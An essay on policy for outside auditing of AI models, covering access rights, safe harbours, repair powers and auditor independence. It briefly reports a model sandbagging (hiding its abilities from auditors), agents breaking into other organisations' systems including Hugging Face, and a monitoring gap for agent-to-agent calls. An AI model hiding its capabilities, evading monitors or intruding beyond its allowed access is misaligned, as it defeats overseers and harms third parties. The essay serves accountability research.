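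Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with US President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, under the accord, the companies will set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the controls are meant to monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems.

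The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. A company that refused to admit its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The accord raises the possibility of making its steps law later. As with the Illinois audits, the auditor checks the company's controls, so a company could comply fully with the accord without letting an outsider examine a model's internals.

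### Researchers whom nobody invited

An independent researcher usually starts with an ordinary account. The owner's terms of service limit how it can be used, and they commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will write convincing scam emails aimed at pensioners has to ask it for some, and in the owner's logs those requests look just like a criminal's. The owner can close the account immediately, without going to court, which ends the study. Spreading the questions over several accounts to avoid recognition may also break the owner's rules.

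In the United States, criminal law is less of a threat than many researchers fear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information don't exceed their authorisation merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher with a valid account who asks forbidden questions is therefore fairly safe from prosecution under the Act. The law is less clear about someone who returns under another name after a ban. Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a study of political bias may not count as security research. The owner could also sue for breach of contract.

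Copyright law adds another risk, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for studies of generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles they described came from the platforms' own rules and account bans. By that reasoning, copyright law is a smaller obstacle for researchers than the restrictions that owners impose.

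In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that owners make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Owners would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts for doing the research (a technical safe harbour). To keep criminals from claiming this protection, a university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, or the owner could run a fair appeals process. Longpre and colleagues preferred not to leave the vetting to owners, who could favour researchers unlikely to embarrass them.

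Owners have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its legal promise to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice go further and promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. However, that promise is part of the Code's rules on systemic risk, so it is little help to someone who studies whether a model rejects tenants with foreign names. Most owners would benefit from outside scrutiny of this subject, though a few would rather avoid it.

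A safe harbour protects a researcher from punishment but doesn't require the owner to give access. The nearest thing to a right of access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Researchers who study systemic risks in the EU can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative.

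A platform that breaks the Digital Services Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Such fines make Article 40 enforceable, but it entitles researchers to data about a service, not to a model's weights. It applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service that contains it. It would normally not cover an API sold to businesses.

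### Customers, users and affected people

A customer's access depends mostly on its contract. A large customer may be able to negotiate for test results or early versions, but a small one takes the standard terms. The EU's AI Act adds a modest right for businesses that build their own systems on someone else's model. Under Article 53, the owner must give them documentation that explains what the model can and cannot do. A business that doesn't get this documentation can complain to the AI Office, which has set up a reporting channel for such companies. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the business before closing the case.

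Users and affected people have a different right under Article 15 of the GDPR to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the charity operates in the EU, the woman could obtain a record of her conversation, and the charity could obtain the model's documentation. Neither right would let them look inside the model to see where the old income limit came from.

| Outsider | What they can demand | If the owner refuses |
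|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Any access the evaluation needs, including weights | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government, under the June order | Nothing; access is voluntary | No fine |
| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | If no proper audit takes place, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
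| Auditor under the White House accord | What the company agrees to provide | No announced penalty |
| Approved researcher under the Digital Services Act | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Other independent researcher | Nothing beyond an ordinary account | No remedy; the owner may also close the account |
| Business building on a model in the EU | Documentation of abilities and limits | Complaint to the AI Office |

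### The case for a right of access

Owners test their own models, and they lose money if a bad result delays a release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce this conflict of interest and bring in people with different expertise. Voluntary access only partly solves the problem, because owners can choose whether and when to admit an evaluator, and they are most likely to refuse when they have something to hide.

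A second argument for access is that people outside the company bear the risk. The organisations that AI agents hacked in 2026 had no say in how the owners tested those agents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR after the White House meeting that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. He called for legal liability and regulation rather than more self-policing. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check public companies' books. On this view, the public should have independent checks on an owner's safety claims, as investors do on a company's reported profits.

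Scientists also want access because they can't repeat a measurement without it. This applies to universities as much as to evaluators such as Apollo Research. Publishing the owner's methods doesn't help much if only the owner can apply them to the model.

### The case against

Owners object to access mainly on security grounds, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum they need. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 showed that even a well-funded evaluator can lose control of a test. This risk is a good reason for strict conditions but a weaker reason to deny any right of access, because both the EU and Illinois rules allow such conditions.

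The Forum also worries about trade secrets, as do Cen and Alur. An owner's training methods and test results may be worth more to a competitor than the model's weights. This objection is strongest against a general right for any researcher to see everything, and weaker against access for a regulator whose staff are bound to secrecy.

An audit also costs money and can delay a release, which would be hard on a small developer. Illinois largely avoids this problem by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less. For the largest owners, an annual audit probably costs little compared with training a model.

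The most serious objection is that a poor audit may be worse than none, because people will trust the model more. The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment but warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. In the contest over sandbagging, the only model that the auditors confidently cleared was hiding its abilities. The comparison with accounting also gives some support to the objection, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the scandal. The Transparency Coalition, however, cites the firm's collapse afterwards as proof that auditors have a strong reason to be honest.

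A right to deeper access would partly answer this objection, since fine-tuning later exposed the sandbagging model that auditors had cleared. Such access would not help an auditor whose task is to check paperwork. The danger of false comfort is therefore greatest for audits like those that Illinois requires and the White House accord promises, if the public takes a clean report on a company's procedures to mean that its models are safe.

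### Staff who talk to evaluators

Outsiders with no right of access depend on people inside the company who are willing to explain what a model did and which tests to run. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that help can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

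The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

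The public accounts don't include what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so an outsider can't judge who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell an evaluator, even one it has invited. But if employees don't know what they're allowed to share, they may share less than the company would allow, and the evaluator won't know what it missed.

Whistleblower laws offer only limited help with this. The Illinois Act, for example, will protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the people they may tell.

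## Whether a right to inspect should bring a power to change

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to read an AI company's safety records but not order it to change anything. The European Commission can already examine a model and then require its owner to reduce a serious risk. Whether someone who may inspect a model should also have a say in changing it depends partly on how far inspecting and changing rely on the same access.

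### Where auditing and steering overlap

When an owner removes a feature from its API, auditors and customers often both lose a tool. Prefilling and token probabilities were useful to both groups, but Anthropic's newest models don't allow prefilling, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't return token probabilities.

Some tools also work by changing the model they measure. In the sandbagging contest, auditors used fine-tuning to expose a model that was hiding its abilities. Steering vectors can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, which lets an evaluator see how it behaves without that awareness. A law that let auditors study a model but never alter it would rule out some of the most informative tests. The EU's rules avoid this by letting the Commission modify a model during an evaluation. An evaluator can make such changes to a separate copy, so they need not affect any user.

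But most steering needs no special right. The charity can already write the new income limit into its system prompt, whatever legal rights auditors have.

Much of auditing also has little to do with a model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine how a company protects its weights, uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. In March 2026, the evaluator METR tried something similar at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company, the kind of arrangement that the EU's AI Office is now considering. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the software that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found a bug that left the agents' calls to other agents unmonitored. A prompt or steering vector could not have fixed the bug, because it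 was in the monitoring software.

Auditors may also need to interview staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

Auditing and steering should be debated together when they depend on the same technical features, such as token probabilities, activations and fine-tuning. Rules on giving auditors documents and interviews don't have to settle what customers may do to a model.

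### The case for joining inspection and change

One argument for combining a right to inspect with a power to change is that owners ignore findings that nobody can enforce. The best evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. The centre's researchers examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards in particular models or companies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

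The study counts only public responses. A company that read a report and quietly added a filter would appear to have done nothing, so owners may have ignored far fewer than 86% of the findings. Some owners also act without being forced to, as Anthropic did when it fixed the monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, and as the companies named in *Gender Shades* did. The evidence therefore supports requiring owners to respond in public more than it supports letting auditors make the repairs.

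Another argument for letting auditors change a model is that whoever finds a fault understands it best. After weeks of testing, an auditor may know which questions trigger the fault and how far it extends. But the owner knows how it trained the model and can better judge what else a repair might break. The charity, for example, knows the correct income limit but not which weights produce the old one.

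An auditor's knowledge is especially useful for checking a repair. IBM's own test of its updated software gave a much lower error rate than the outside researchers found when they repeated *Gender Shades*. A right to repeat the test would use the auditor's knowledge without giving the auditor control of the model. The auditor should try to look like an ordinary user, because the research lab Transluce found that models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but models gave AI company employees more cautious answers.

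The last argument is that people harmed by a model need redress. The woman who didn't claim her benefit needs the money she missed, and an audit report won't give it to her. But a court could award compensation, or a regulator could order a correction, using evidence that someone else gathered, so she doesn't need to inspect the model herself. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests may not provide everything a legal claim needs. That is a reason to let claimants use the findings of deeper audits, which they can't do if the owner keeps the reports secret.

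The law can also connect a finding to a remedy without giving the auditor any power to change the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) points out that assessing a system against a defined standard can trigger compulsory repairs or determine whether a company may sell the system. Suppose a law required benefits assistants to give the official income limit in 99% of their answers. An auditor would only have to measure the rate, and the law would determine what happened if the assistant failed.

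New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish a summary of the yearly audit, but not to act on the results. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) suggests that the law has done little to change employers' behaviour, though it attributes this to the law's narrow scope.

### The case for keeping them apart

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, and designs a filter to stop it. If the same auditor tests the filter a year later, it will be judging its own work. It has a reason to report success, and even an honest auditor may test only for the dangers it had in mind when it designed the filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

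The owner could hire a different auditor to check a repair, but few organisations have the necessary skills, and each one that helps with the repair leaves fewer to check it. Auditors can still recommend repairs in their reports, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. For example, an auditor could report that a monitor misses calls between agents but leave the owner to design the new monitor.

Shared work also makes it harder to decide who is liable. If the filter blocked correct advice about an overdose and a patient died, the owner could blame the auditor's design, and the auditor could blame the owner for installing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against a "liability gap", in which neither is liable. Auditors also have much less money than the companies they examine, so they may avoid the riskiest systems for fear of being sued.

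A law could close this gap by making the owner liable for every change it installs, whoever designed it. But the owner would then reasonably insist on deciding which changes to install, so the auditor could again only make recommendations.

Another objection is that changing a model affects all its users, who may disagree about what is correct. An auditor who thought a model's account of a border dispute was unfair could change what people on both sides of the border read. But owners already make such choices for everyone, and users didn't elect them either. Disagreement among users is a reason to hold whoever decides accountable, rather than to leave every decision to the owner. It also matters much less when a question has an official answer, such as what an income limit is.

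Write access creates a risk of tampering that read access does not, although the risk matrix written for RUSI rates read access as the greater theft risk. Auditors can protect users by changing only an isolated copy of the model, but they must still keep that copy secure.

Most of these objections apply to an auditor who designs or installs a repair. They are weaker against a regulator that orders an owner to bring an error rate below 1%, because the owner still designs the repair and the regulator needs no write access. Users still disagree, but a public body must answer for its decision in ways a private auditor does not.

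### How other industries divide the work

| Industry in the United States | Who finds faults | Who can order a change | Who makes the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | An outside accountant | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company |
| Drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), companies and doctors | The FDA | The company |
| Aviation accidents | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Airlines, manufacturers or the FAA itself |

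Financial audit has an explicit rule against self-review. In judging whether an accountant is independent, the SEC (2021) considers whether a service "places the accountant in the position of auditing his or her own work" and whether the accountant acts as the client's management. In 2019, the accounting firm PwC paid $7.9 million to settle charges that included breaking the independence rules. According to Zuckerman Law's *Auditor Independence Whistleblower Lawyers*, PwC had made decisions about the design of software for a client's financial reporting while auditing that client.

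In drug regulation, one agency can both investigate a danger and order a change. Under section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, when the FDA believes new safety information belongs on a drug's label, it notifies the company. The company has 30 days to propose a change or explain in writing why none is needed. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides normally have up to 30 days to discuss it, and the agency then has 15 days to order a change.

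The NTSB investigates aviation accidents but can't order anyone to act on its recommendations. The federal statute *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* (US Code, 2015) requires the secretary to reply to each one in writing within 90 days, saying whether he or she intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The statute also requires a timetable for any part the secretary adopts and detailed reasons for any refusal, and it makes the replies public. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

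The NTSB then grades the replies. PHMSA, which regulates hazardous cargo, lists the grades in its *Aviation Recommendations*, including "Open Unacceptable Response". A bad grade is embarrassing, but it doesn't compel anyone to act.

In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB later said the number of arrivals allowed per hour had contributed to congestion at the airport. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the FAA replied that it would decide whether to change that number after an analysis in 2027. The Department of Transportation and its inspector general did agree to audit the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation.

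In all three industries, the outside inspector leaves the repair to someone else. They differ mainly in whether the inspector can order it. An agency that can order repairs doesn't have to persuade another body to act, but it may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong to approve a product. The NTSB can criticise the FAA's decisions more freely because it did not make them.

Changing one fact in a model's weights without affecting others is harder than rewriting one line of a drug label. An order to correct a model should therefore specify the required result and how to test for it, and let the owner choose the method.

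### Arrangements between the two extremes

An auditor could report a fault and leave it to a regulator to order a repair. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators in embedded assessments first take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. If the problem is especially serious or remains unsolved, they would go to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

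This gives the owner a chance to act quickly, as Anthropic did, and lets the auditor go to the government if the owner doesn't act. It requires a government body with the power to act, which the EU has and the United States largely lacks. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, owners may also refuse to admit evaluators who can report them to the government.

A less demanding arrangement would require the owner to fix each fault or explain why not. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The owner would then publish the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, its reasons for rejecting any others, and regular updates. This resembles the aviation rule, but that rule binds a government department, so a law that imposed the same duty on a private company would go further.

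The duty would address the problem the Belfer Center measured, because outsiders would know what the owner had decided about each finding. An owner could still give a weak excuse and do nothing, so auditors would need to grade its replies and retest its fixes.

The arrangement also fails if the owner can remove a finding from the report. In July and August 2026, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under their agreement, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues want a much narrower right to redact, and they want evaluators to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

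Customers could also have the right to change only their own copy of a model, through hosted fine-tuning or a similar service. An English charity and a Scottish one could train their copies to follow different rules without affecting each other. The owner would need to test each variant, because fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Separate copies would avoid most disputes over what is correct for everyone, but other customers would still have the original fault. Such a right would also reverse OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service.

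A duty to fix or explain is the best starting point for ordinary faults. The charity would know by a fixed date whether to expect a correction or keep relying on its own system prompt. A public body should also be able to order a repair when a fault could seriously harm many people, because an owner's explanation would not protect them.

### Whether the auditor is independent

All these arrangements need auditors who are willing to report bad news. The White House accord promises independent assessments, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that designed its safety controls and still claim to have kept its promise. The accord does have this gap, but Desai's proposed remedies, which include accreditation where appropriate,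 call for caution because her firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and forbids payments that depend on the result. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard still has large loopholes. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

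Under SEC rules, an accounting firm generally loses its independence if a member of its audit team moves into a senior financial reporting role at the client without waiting at least a year. Such rules would be difficult to copy in AI, where many of the few qualified people have worked for the leading companies or own shares in them. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but allowing other team members to do so if they disclose their holdings.

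Dependence on a client's fees is also hard to avoid. Other professions often treat a client as a possible threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal amounts would get 20% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they assess.

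An owner that chooses and pays its auditor may also influence what the auditor examines. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Even an auditor with no financial conflict could produce a misleading report if the owner excluded its most dangerous systems from the audit.

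Auditors who work inside a company for months may also come to identify with it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving them desks beside the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before joining a company they assessed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

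An auditor with no ties to the company's money or staff may not be independent enough when AI does much of the auditing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the auditor's AI agent may run on the owner's servers or belong to the same model family as the system under audit. Related models can miss the same fault, even if the people using them have no connection to each other. The paper therefore proposes grading independence instead of just declaring it. Under such a scheme, an auditor with no financial ties to Anthropic would get a lower grade for using Claude to audit Claude than for using an unrelated model.
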